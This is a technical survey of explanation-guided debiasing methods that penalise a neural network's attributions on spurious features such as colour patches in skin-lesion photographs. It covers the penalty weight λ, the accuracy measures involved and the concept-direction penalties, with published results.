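# Removing spurious features while preserving accuracy in explanation-guided model debiasing

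## What is explanation-guided debiasing, and what does the penalty weight control?

Explanation-guided debiasing methods train a neural network not to rely on a feature that happens to predict the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. During training, a program computes an explanation of each prediction and measures how much of that explanation falls on the unwanted feature. It multiplies this amount by a penalty weight, written λ (lambda), and adds the result to the loss, the number that training minimises. Raising λ pushes the network harder away from the unwanted feature. It can also lower measured accuracy, though whether the drop means the network has become worse at the task depends on the test data.

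Skin-cancer classification is a well-studied example. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a large collection of photographs of skin lesions. About half of the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch (a colour calibration chart), but none of those of malignant lesions do. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary image network on the collection and found that the network used the patches as a sign that a lesion was benign.

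Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured how much harm this could do. They pasted patches into 361 test photographs of malignant lesions, leaving the lesions uncovered. The classifier's sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it caught) fell from 0.886 to 0.191. When they painted skin over the patches in benign photographs, its specificity (the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared) fell from 0.999 to 0.788. So the classifier did use some information from the lesion itself, but a patch was usually enough to override it. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which presents a method for auditing what networks have learned, lists skin markings, band-aids, rulers and camera reflections as known causes of the same problem in these photographs. It also finds that the more the experimenters contaminated the training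 data with an artefact, the more a network relied on it.

A feature like the patch is called a spurious feature, or shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data, but the model should not rely on it because the link may not hold elsewhere. The spurious feature under study in a dataset is called the confounder. Much of the literature also uses the term "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to signals unrelated to the sums.

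Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) define core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that tend to occur with it but are not part of it, so a mountain is spurious for the class "ski" and core for the class "volcano". They asked crowd workers to label the features that best predicted each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as core or spurious, and found at least one spurious feature for 357 classes. They also note that a spurious feature can be useful. For example, a flame may hide the matchstick under it but is still decent evidence that a matchstick is there.

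### Explanations and masks

The explanations are mostly attributions, which score each part of the input, such as each pixel, for its contribution to a particular prediction. Attributions can also score features inside the network. A heatmap shows the scores as colours laid over a photograph. In the heatmaps in *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023), red marks evidence for a prediction and blue marks evidence against it. One example shows a hair-colour classifier that treats a shirt collar as evidence against blonde hair, because its training photographs contained so many dark-haired men in suits.

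A heatmap made after training can expose this kind of problem but does not change the network. *CAMEO* (2026), a framework for fairer skin-condition classifiers, identifies this limitation as a gap in current practice. Explanation-guided methods close the gap by making the attribution part of training.

Explanation-guided debiasing needs someone to identify which attributions are wrong. They usually do this with a mask, an image-sized grid that marks each pixel as relevant or irrelevant. Some masks outline the confounder. Others outline the object, and researchers often call these rationales, meaning the evidence a person considers right for the answer. Drawing masks by hand is expensive, so several groups have looked for ways to avoid or reduce it. Rieger and colleagues wrote a rule that found the patches by their colour, which differs from that of skin. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature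 Attribution* (2025) reports that its method could mitigate shortcuts with annotations on only 20% of the training examples. Dreyer and colleagues' method, which works on the network's internal activations, needs only a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains the confounder.

The model learns the judgement of whoever made the masks, including their mistakes. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels would.

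### The penalised loss

In words, the loss is:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation penalty

The task loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and the explanation penalty measures how far the attributions are from what the mask allows. If the mask marks a patch as irrelevant, for instance, the penalty can be the sum of the squared attribution scores inside the patch, which is zero only when every score there is zero. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower the total. The explanation method must be differentiable so that the training program can compute how a small change in each weight would change the explanation.

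Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used a loss of this form in *Right for the Right Reasons* and labelled its two main terms "right answers" and "right reasons". They considered deleting the marked parts of the input but decided against it because human masks may be imprecise. A penalty discourages the model from using the marked region but leaves the information in the input. The same formula is still the standard one in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026). Some versions add another term with its own weight, such as one in *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) that keeps the explanations simple and readable.

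The formula can also apply to data other than images. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), on the automatic marking of spoken English, describes a penalty on the squared gradient of the predicted score with respect to a shortcut feature. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the feature changes.

At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes and only the labels shape the network, so it will use the confounder as far as that helps to fit them. At a moderate λ, relying on the confounder adds to the total loss, so the network does best by fitting the labels through other features where it can. At a very large λ, the task loss has little influence, and the network can satisfy the penalty without learning the task. For example, a network that gives the same output for every image has zero attributions everywhere, on both the confounder and the lesion.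 Ross and colleagues observed in 2017 that their model did no better than random guessing when λ was too high. Dreyer and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy on images with the confounder rose with λ up to a point and then fell.

At intermediate values, λ sets how much extra task loss a one-unit reduction in the penalty can offset. Suppose training could reach two solutions. One uses the shortcut and has a task loss of 0.10 and an explanation penalty of 0.50. The other does not use the confounder and has a task loss of 0.30 and a penalty of zero. Their totals are 0.10 + 0.50λ and 0.30, so the shortcut solution has the lower total when λ is below 0.4, and the other solution does when λ is above 0.4.

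Real networks have many intermediate solutions, so the switch can be gradual. Ross and colleagues trained a network on small synthetic images that could be classified by either of two rules, and penalised it for using one of them. As they raised λ and the number of penalised examples, the network switched to the other rule, but across a wide range of settings it used a mixture of both.

If some solution ignores the confounder and still has the lowest possible task loss, its penalty is zero for any λ, so there is no trade-off. For a linear layer that predicts from internal features, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proves that when such a solution exists, a range of squared-attribution penalties all have the same optimum for every λ above zero. The value of λ matters when ignoring the confounder makes the training labels harder to fit.

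A value of λ means little outside its own experiment, because the penalties in different papers have different units. A λ of 1,000 in one paper may be a gentler correction than a λ of 1 in another. Ross and colleagues used λ = 1,000 for most of their experiments because it brought the two terms to a similar size. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), which penalises attributions for a purpose other than debiasing, found its best balance with λ between 0.01 and 0.50.

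### Three test conditions

The effect of λ on accuracy depends on what happens to the confounder in the test data.

- In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data in which the confounder goes with the label as it did in training. An ordinary held-out portion of the dataset gives this figure.
- Clean accuracy is accuracy on test data from which the confounder is absent.
- Shifted accuracy is accuracy on test data in which the confounder is present but its training link to the label is broken.

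Test sets break the link between the confounder and the label in different ways. Dembinsky and colleagues assign the confounder at random. Dreyer and colleagues, in their controlled experiments, insert it into every test image. Nauta and colleagues put patches only on malignant lesions, where the shortcut is always wrong. A classifier that uses only the patch would score 50% on two equal classes under random assignment, but 0% on malignant lesions that all carry a patch. Accuracies on shifted test sets from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each set was made.

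Papers use "clean accuracy" to mean different things. Dreyer and colleagues mean accuracy on images without the inserted artefact, which is the sense defined above. Singla and colleagues mean accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, which still contain spurious features, so their measure is much closer to in-distribution accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues call a dataset "clean" when its training data have no shortcut linked to the class. A statement that a method "preserves clean accuracy" could therefore mean that the network does well without the confounder, or only that it still does well on data where the confounder helps.

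Accuracy can also be measured separately for groups within the test data. With two classes and a confounder that is either present or absent, there are four groups, because each class is split into images with the confounder and images without it. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies. Average group accuracy is their unweighted mean, so a group of ten images counts as much as a group of a thousand. It equals overall accuracy when all the groups are the same size.

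### A worked case

In a hypothetical dataset with two equally large classes, A and B, a watermark agrees with the label in 98% of the images. Most images of class B carry it and most images of class A do not. One model uses only the watermark, while another doesn't use it at all and classifies 90% of the images correctly in every group.

| | Share of the data | Model that uses only the watermark | Model that ignores the watermark |
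|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, no watermark | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| Class A, watermark | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Class B, no watermark | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Class B, watermark | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| In-distribution accuracy | | 98% | 90% |
| Average group accuracy | | 50% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

If a penalty turned the watermark model into the other one, in-distribution accuracy would fall by 8 points, but average group accuracy would rise by 40 points and worst-group accuracy would rise from 0% to 90%. Judged only on the ordinary test set, the penalty would seem to have harmed the model. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point about their own results. A shortcut still gives correct answers on in-distribution data, so a model that stops using it can lose accuracy there while becoming more robust. In this example, any model that ignores the watermark will score lower than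 the watermark model on the ordinary test set unless its accuracy on the real task exceeds 98%.

A model that combines the two sources can look better than a model that uses only one. If it classified every image in the two large groups correctly, and 40% of those in the two small groups, it would score 98.8% in distribution, with an average group accuracy of 70%. Ordinary training rewards a good fit to the labels, so it is likely to produce a model with roughly these accuracies.

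The proportions come from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, in which Delzer and Bender (2026) built several datasets with groups of 49, 1, 1 and 49%. One of their uncorrected networks behaved almost exactly like the watermark model. The network had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the background's brightness was the confounder. On validation data it reached 97.5% overall accuracy, 49.7% average group accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. The worst-group figure is fragile because the validation set held only two images in each small group, but the results were similar on a balanced test set of 1,600 images, with 51.1% average group accuracy and 1.8% in the worst group. On the training data the network scored 100% in every group because it had memorised the few exceptions, so its training accuracy did not reveal the shortcut.

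### What can change as λ rises

Accuracy under each of these conditions is one of three quantities to track as λ increases. Another is confounder relevance, which is either the share of the attribution that falls on the confounder or the measured sensitivity of the output to it. The penalty is usually meant to reduce this relevance, so Delzer and Bender describe λ as controlling the trade-off between prediction accuracy and suppression of the confounder.

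The remaining quantity is explanation quality, which includes plausibility and fidelity. Plausibility is agreement with the region or reason that a human marked as right. Fidelity is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. If an uncorrected skin classifier's heatmap highlights a coloured patch, the explanation may have high fidelity but very low plausibility, because the model relies on the patch when it should not. After training with a penalty, the opposite can happen, and the heatmap highlights the lesion even though adding a patch still changes the prediction.

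## How do penalties on input explanations push a network off a shortcut?

Most penalties on input explanations build on the loss that Ross and colleagues published in 2017 as "right for the right reasons", often shortened to RRR. For a single image, the loss is:

loss = −log p(y) + λ Σ (m·g)² + β Σ θ²

The first term is the task loss, here the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability p(y). The second term is the explanation penalty, summed over the pixels. The mask m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 otherwise, and the input gradient g is the rate at which the network's output changes as a pixel changes. The last term is weight decay, the sum of the squared network weights θ, which favours smooth functions.

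The output in g is the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes, which gave slightly more stable results than the log-probability of the predicted class alone. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant pixels, because those gradients should often be small when the network is confident and their ideal size is not known in advance.

An image without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so annotated and unannotated images can go into the same training set. Ross and colleagues switched the network to the other rule on small synthetic images with only 50 annotated examples (0.2% of the data), as long as every training batch included some of them.

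### One training step

The program runs the image through the network to get the class probabilities. It then works backwards from the output to the pixels to get the gradient g, keeps only the values under the mask, squares them and adds them up. Finally, it calculates how the total loss changes with each weight and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Training with the penalty requires a second derivative, because the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels and training has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights.

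Suppose a very small network outputs v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where x₁ is a useful feature, x₂ is the confounder, v = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. The output's gradient with respect to the confounder is v·w₂ = 2. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, and its derivative is 0.4 with respect to w₂ and 0.8 with respect to v. At a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty alone moves w₂ to 1.96 and v to 0.92. The output's sensitivity to the confounder falls by about 10%, from 2 to 1.80, but its sensitivity to the useful feature also falls by 8%, from 0.50 to 0.46, because both features pass through v. Training on the task loss then has to raise w₁ to restore the sensitivity to the useful feature.

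Ross and colleagues tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey square to one corner of each image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square identifies the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network had a training accuracy of 99.6% and a shifted accuracy of 55%. With the penalty, it did as well as the same network trained and tested on ordinary MNIST, which reached 96%. They also added flower measurements to a table of tumour measurements as the confounder. An unpenalised network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, while a penalised network scored almost the same with and without them.

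### Other explanations in the same loss

Later methods kept the structure of this loss and replaced the gradient. Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition, which splits the network's raw class scores into a part from a chosen group of pixels and a remainder. Both parts pass forward through every layer, so the explanation is ready at the same time as the prediction and training needs only first derivatives. The penalty is the absolute difference between the group's part and a target value, which is zero for a coloured patch. Unlike a gradient, which describes tiny changes to single pixels, this score covers the whole patch's contribution, including how its pixels combine.

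On skin photographs without patches, Rieger and colleagues' unpenalised network had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.56. The score rose to 0.61 with the contextual decomposition penalty and fell to 0.46 with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty was at a disadvantage because it needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and could not search widely for good settings.

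*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) found a much smaller difference on the same photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 55.9% without a penalty, 60.2% with the gradient penalty and 60.9% with contextual decomposition. On two other datasets, contextual decomposition did no better than ordinary training. Heo and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy with Rieger and colleagues' results may come from using different metrics and from training a small network from scratch instead of starting from a pretrained one.

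In *Right for Better Reasons* (2021), Shao, Skryagin and colleagues multiplied the input gradient by a score based on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples changed. The full formula requires inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives, so they replaced that matrix with the identity matrix. A pixel then gets a high score if changing it would alter both the prediction and what the network learns from the image.

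One test of the method used photographs of horses and dogs in which a source tag was the confounder. With the tag replaced by noise, accuracy was 71% for the unpenalised network, 81% with the gradient penalty and 84% with this method. But with everything except the tag replaced by noise, the network trained with this method still scored 76%, against 74% for the unpenalised one, so it could evidently still use the tag. The result was clearer for photographs of plant leaves, where the background was the confounder. With only the background left intact, accuracy fell from 70% to 51%, which is close to guessing.

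Zhang, Williams and Toni penalised the network's internal activations in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2024). They had trained networks on chest X-rays with text tags in the corners, and found that the tags could reappear in the deeper layers under the gradient and influence penalties. Convolutional layers keep the spatial layout of the image, so a corner of the X-ray corresponds to a corner of each layer's activation map. Their program widens the mask by a pixel, shrinks it to the size of each chosen layer and penalises the sum of the activations beneath it. For networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for any negative input, they prove that pushing these activations to zero also brings the masked input gradients to zero.

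### Small gradients at the training images

A gradient describes the output's behavior only very close to a given image, so the output can be flat around all the training images and still change a lot between them.

For example, suppose the network's raw score depends on the strength s of a patch as s − sin(2πs)/(2π). The slope is 1 − cos(2πs), which is zero at s = 0 and s = 1. If every training photograph has either no patch or a full-strength one, the gradient penalty is zero on all of them, whatever the value of λ, even though adding a full-strength patch raises the score by 1.

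The penalty can also miss a shortcut, depending on which output it differentiates. With two classes, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the raw score, where p is the probability of one class. The penalized gradient is therefore zero when p is 0.5, however much the raw score depends on the patch.

Heo and colleagues showed the problem in a network trained on points with two coordinates. They penalised the gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate so that the network would classify by the horizontal one alone, which should have made the boundary between the classes a vertical line. The boundary was nearly vertical at the training points but curved between them, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

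A mathematical analysis of the problem uses a Gaussian process, a standard model for inferring a function from data points. It shows that even if the gradient for the shortcut feature is exactly zero at every training point, the output still changes as that feature changes. The minimum size of that change shrinks only when the whole function becomes smoother.

Smoothing the whole function also weakens the network's response to useful features. On their digit images, Heo and colleagues compared the median gradient in the decoy region with the median in the rest of the image, which contains the digit. The gradient penalty reduced the decoy median to only 0.0023, but that was still 26% of the median in the rest of the image, so the network had become less sensitive to both.

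*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also questions how much of the improvement came from the penalty. In its experiments on Decoy MNIST, removing masks from the training data while keeping the weight decay fixed barely changed the older methods' accuracy, whereas changing the weight decay made it fall quickly. The paper suggests that weight decay may have accounted for much of the improvement in earlier studies, or at least that those results depended on it.

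### Training against changes to the masked region

Heo and colleagues' remedy is to train directly on altered images:

loss = task loss on the image + α × the highest task loss after any allowed change to the masked pixels

A limit κ sets how much each masked pixel may change. If the network still gives the right label after the worst change within that limit, it can't be relying much on those pixels within that range. This constrains the network between training images, which the gradient penalty does not do. The analysis of this method gives an upper bound on how much the output can change, and searching more thoroughly for the worst change tightens this bound without extra smoothing.

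Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so the paper tries several approximations. One averages the loss over random noise. Another takes seven steps towards a higher loss, as in adversarial training, where a network learns from deliberately misleading inputs. A third uses interval bound propagation, which gives each masked pixel a range of values and calculates the range of possible outputs. The interval method can't miss a bad change within the limit, but its ranges become too wide to be useful in large networks.

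These methods work less well when the masked region is large. Heo and colleagues prove this for a linear model with D irrelevant features that reveal the label exactly and one relevant feature that gives it with noise of variance 1/K. After training with random noise on the irrelevant features, the relevant feature gets K/(D + K) of the total weight. If K is 10, that is half when there are 10 irrelevant features, but about 1% when there are 1,000.

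Combining the perturbation loss with the gradient penalty worked much better than using either alone on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image. Accuracy on the worst digit was 10.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 51.4% with the seven-step perturbation method and 95.8% with both. On plant leaves, combining the interval method with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worst class from 54.8% to 80.1%. The improvement on skin lesions was smaller, from 55.9% to 67.5% at best.

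A limit on individual pixel changes also doesn't cover every way a patch can change. When Heo and colleagues replaced the patches on benign lesions with skin colour, accuracy on those photographs fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the seven-step network and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the interval network. Both results varied by about 17 points between runs.

### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* keeps the gradient but looks for its largest value near each image. The method is called R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons":

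loss = task loss + λ × the largest masked gradient at any point within distance ε of the image, moving only the masked pixels

In the patch example above, the gradient is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 but reaches 2 halfway between them. If ε is at least 0.5, the R4 penalty includes that peak. If the masked gradient never exceeds δ within the region, moving the masked pixels by a distance ε cannot change the output by more than δε.

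The maximum is again too hard to find exactly, and the approximations resemble those of Heo and colleagues. Rand-R4 samples random points and keeps the worst, Adv-R4 moves step by step towards a bad point, and Cert-R4 uses intervals to calculate an upper limit on the maximum.

However, the loss penalises the size of the gradient, while these approximations measure how much the gradient changes between the image and nearby points. If the output rises linearly with the confounder, the gradient is the same everywhere and the approximations give zero, even though the network relies on the confounder. The guarantee alone therefore can't explain the good results below.

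The experiments used six datasets, including Decoy MNIST, the skin photographs and the plant leaves. Two others were Decoy DERM, which adds coloured corner patches to small images of skin lesions, and Decoy IMDB, a set of film reviews. In Decoy IMDB, every positive training review begins with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contains one of the two words at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of the datasets.

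| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB | Skin photographs | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Interval method with gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | – | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
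| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

The sixth dataset was a small subset of Salient ImageNet, which marks core and spurious regions in ImageNet photographs. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, while Adv-R4 kept it at 99.1% and made the network rely more on the core regions.

R4 reportedly improves accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average over earlier explanation-guided methods. That figure is consistent with comparing the best R4 version to the best earlier method on each dataset, where the gain in average accuracy ranges from 1.1 points on the skin photographs to 12.8 on the film reviews. No version was best on every dataset. Rand-R4 scored highest on the skin photographs, but its worst-group accuracy on the plant leaves varied by 29 points between runs. Cert-R4 did best on most of the image datasets, but its accuracy dropped rapidly when the experimenters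 changed the network's size.

### Penalising whole regions

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating all pixels outside the object alike. Its method divides each image into 50 regions and searches for the few that matter most to the prediction. A set of regions scores highly if the network predicts the right label confidently from those regions alone and less confidently when they are hidden.

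The program ranks the regions by adding them one at a time. If the top region lies outside the object, the penalty is that region's score. For each later region outside the object, the penalty is the amount by which it raised the score of the regions already chosen, so background regions that add nothing to the prediction aren't penalized. The search isn't differentiable, so the program holds the ranking fixed and then adjusts the weights to lower the scores of the penalized regions. It does this only once every ten training steps, and only for images that the network already classifies correctly with confidence.

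Chen and colleagues' method had higher average accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in all six combinations of two datasets and three network types. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 14.7 points, but on the network with the largest gain, the gradient penalty improved accuracy by almost as much, 14.5 points. They also used the same masks to remove or swap image backgrounds before training. These simpler approaches averaged 67.6% and 67.4% accuracy over the six comparisons, against 68.6% for the main method.

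In a further test, an AI agent was trained to click the right button in screenshots of phone apps. The share of correct clicks rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. Each method had only one training run. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, which would make the difference three clicks.

None of these tests broke the link between a known confounder and the label, and what Chen and colleagues call "clean" accuracy is close to in-distribution accuracy. The results show that the constraint need not lower accuracy on ordinary images, but they are weak evidence that it removes a shortcut.

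### Annotation, cost and the scale of λ

The penalties differ widely in what they require and how much they slow training. Training times in the table are multiples of the time without a penalty, and come from different machines and networks.

| Penalty | Annotation | Training time | λ used or searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Mask of irrelevant pixels | 2.3 to 4.7 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁶ |
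| Contextual decomposition | Groups of pixels, with a target importance for each | One ordinary forward and backward pass for each batch | 1 to 1,000 |
| Influence functions | Mask of irrelevant pixels | 5.3 to 7.1 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹ |
| Activations | Mask, drawn by a person or generated by another network | About the same | 10⁻⁹ to 1 |
| Perturbation loss | Mask of irrelevant pixels | 2.2 times (intervals), 4.9 times (seven steps) | 0.5 to 1 (α, intervals) |
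| R4 | Mask of irrelevant pixels | Up to 4 times the usual calculation for its intervals | Depends on the gradient's units |
| Region selection | Outline or box around the object | 1.8 to 10.9 times | 0.5 |

The gradient and influence penalties are slow largely because they require second derivatives, which also take up memory. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, a common image network, the gradient penalty raised memory use from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes, while the activation penalty left it at 4.4. Training with the influence penalty ran out of memory on DenseNet-121, a network with many more layers. The perturbation and region methods are slow because they usually have to run the network several times on altered copies of each image.

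The activation penalty can also reduce annotation work. Zhang and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the confounder, then marked as irrelevant whatever the teacher did not use in the contaminated images. They report that the penalty still worked well when the teacher was trained on as little as 1% of the data.

λ varies so widely partly because a gradient depends on the units of the input. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes every gradient 255 times smaller and the squared penalty about 65,000 times smaller, so λ must be about 65,000 times larger to have the same effect. The influence penalty squares the product of two sensitivities, so if both become ten times smaller, the penalty becomes 10,000 times smaller. Shao and colleagues set the influence penalty's λ to 10⁻⁹ on one dataset and 10⁸ on another.

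The size of an activation penalty depends on how large the activations are and how many lie under the mask. Choosing a weight for the perturbation loss is easier because both of its terms are ordinary task losses. In Chen and colleagues' image experiments, each region score is computed from two probabilities and lies between 0 and 2, so a weight of 0.5 is already substantial.

### Masks that cover the whole image

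All these methods need the confounder to occupy a specific region of the input. A mask can outline a patch or a tag, but brightness or a colour cast affects every pixel, so a mask for it would have to cover the whole image, including the object.

When the whole image is masked, the gradient penalty shrinks every input gradient. Ross and colleagues note that this can help a network generalise, but it no longer steers the network away from any particular rule. In a two-pixel image, for example, a network with output x₁ + x₂ responds to overall brightness, and one with output x₁ − x₂ responds only to the contrast between the pixels. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so with both pixels masked the sum of squares is 2 for both networks, and the penalty cannot favour the one that ignores brightness. Perturbation training has the same difficulty, because the allowed changes to a fully masked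 image include changes to the object itself.

Masks that are too large cause a milder form of the problem. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* tested R4 with masks that were misplaced, shifted, shrunken or enlarged. Enlarged masks did the most harm because they also suppressed useful features.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't use feedback such as "colour is not relevant". Rieger and colleagues partly solved this problem for coloured digits. They used contextual decomposition, which can score pixels singly or in combination, and set the target importance of every single pixel to zero. The network then had to rely on combinations of pixels, which carry the digit's shape. This works only when the confounder is visible in single pixels and the useful feature is not.

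In the two-pixel example, a different penalty, on the sum of the two gradients, would distinguish the networks. Brightening the image changes both pixels by the same amount, so this sum measures a network's sensitivity to brightness. The sum is 2 for the first network and 0 for the second. To use this penalty, someone has to specify a direction of change instead of a set of pixels.

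## How do penalties on a concept direction inside the network work?

A penalty on a direction of change can also act on a network's internal activations. Dreyer and colleagues tested one on brightness, a confounder with no location to mask. They brightened some hand X-rays in one age group so that a network trained to estimate bone age would use brightness as a shortcut. An input-gradient penalty with a mask over the whole image left VGG-16's accuracy on brightened X-rays at 49.8%, whereas a penalty on a direction inside the network raised it to 77.7%.

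Brightness has a simple direction in pixel space, but a shirt collar changes different pixels in every photograph. The deeper layers of a network tend to represent features like collars more consistently, so it is easier to find a direction for them there. Researchers call this direction a concept activation vector (CAV). It has one number for each neuron or channel in a layer, and these numbers describe how the layer's activations change when the confounder is present.

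Computing a CAV takes only a yes-or-no label for each image. Spectral Relevance Analysis can reduce this work by grouping similar heatmaps, so that a person can label a whole group at once. Delzer and Bender found that it worked poorly with complex features and with datasets in which very few images broke the link between the confounder and the label.

### Computing a CAV

The first step is to split the network at a chosen layer. The layers up to that point turn an image x into activations a(x), and the remaining layers, called the head, turn the activations into class scores. Dreyer and colleagues split their networks after the last convolutional layer and kept only the highest activation in each channel.

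The next step is to collect activations from images with and without the confounder, which should all come from the same class. In the skin-lesion photographs, for example, only benign lesions have coloured patches. Comparing all patched images with all unpatched ones would therefore mix the effect of the patch with the difference between benign and malignant lesions, and a penalty on the resulting direction would also suppress useful features.

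The older way to get the direction is to train a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine (SVM), to tell the two sets of activations apart, and to use its weights as the CAV. The alternative is to measure how each activation varies with the confounder label t, which is 1 for images with the confounder and 0 for the others:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

The bars mark averages over the labelled images. Dreyer and colleagues call this a signal CAV. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a rescaled version that points in the same direction, called a pattern CAV, and shows that with yes-or-no labels it equals the mean activation with the confounder minus the mean activation without it.

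### Why classifier weights can point the wrong way

A classifier's weights give the direction that best separates two sets of activations, which may differ from the direction in which the confounder moves them. Suppose a confounder raises neuron 1 by one unit and has no effect on neuron 2, so the true direction is (1, 0). Image contrast also makes both neurons rise and fall together. The classifier can cancel much of this shared variation by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1. If the shared variation has a variance of 0.5 in each neuron and independent noise adds 0.1, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.83), about 40 degrees away from the true direction. The difference between the two sets' means is still (1, 0) on average, because contrast varies in the same way in both sets.

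The scale of the activations causes another problem. Suppose the true direction and the classifier's weights are both (1, 1). Multiplying the first neuron's activations by 10 changes the true direction to (10, 1). An unregularised logistic regression compensates by dividing its first weight by 10, which gives (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees from the true direction. The pattern CAV becomes (10, 1), which matches the true direction.

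Pahde and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They also point out that classifier weights are still better for detecting whether an image contains a concept, because the classifier is trained for that task.

### Testing the direction

When experimenters can insert the confounder themselves, they can check a CAV directly. Dreyer and colleagues ran each image through the network with and without the confounder and calculated the cosine similarity between the change in activations and the CAV. A similarity of 100% means the directions are identical, and 0% means they are at right angles.

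The experiments used brightness in the X-rays, a timestamp in ImageNet photographs, and an almost invisible message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values in skin-lesion images. On VGG-16, signal CAVs had an alignment of over 90% with the average change in activations (an angle of less than 26 degrees). CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression all scored below 60% (more than 53 degrees). ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed a similar pattern.

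Alignment with the change in a single image was generally lower, partly because the confounder sometimes barely altered the activations, as when a black timestamp was placed on a dark background. Dreyer and colleagues also made heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each CAV. For the three inserted confounders, these looked equally sensible for well-aligned and badly aligned CAVs, so a plausible heatmap is not enough to validate a direction.

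The alignment test suits signal CAVs particularly well. If experimenters insert a confounder into randomly chosen images of one class, the images with and without it should differ on average only in the confounder. The difference between their mean activations then estimates the average change that the test treats as correct. Natural confounders are harder to isolate. People who wear collars may also differ from others in hair, age or sex, and the difference in means includes those differences too. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) report that CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" often point in similar directions in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because the two often appear together in pictures of men.

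Pahde and colleagues repeated the alignment test on three datasets across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and pattern CAVs were better aligned than SVM CAVs in every layer. Pattern CAVs also stayed accurate when the researchers reduced the number of labelled examples or mislabelled some images as containing the confounder. The quality of the classifier CAVs fell rapidly under the same labelling errors.

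They then used each type of CAV in the penalty described below. The table shows results for VGG-16, where the confounder is brightness in X-rays and a timestamp in skin-lesion images.

| CAV used in the penalty | X-rays, clean accuracy | X-rays, shifted accuracy | Lesions, clean accuracy | Lesions, shifted accuracy | Share of attribution on the timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78% | 50% | 82% | 28% | 62% |
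| Logistic regression | 72% | 63% | 82% | 37% | 54% |
| SVM | 69% | 70% | 81% | 36% | 55% |
| Pattern | 78% | 75% | 80% | 69% | 26% |

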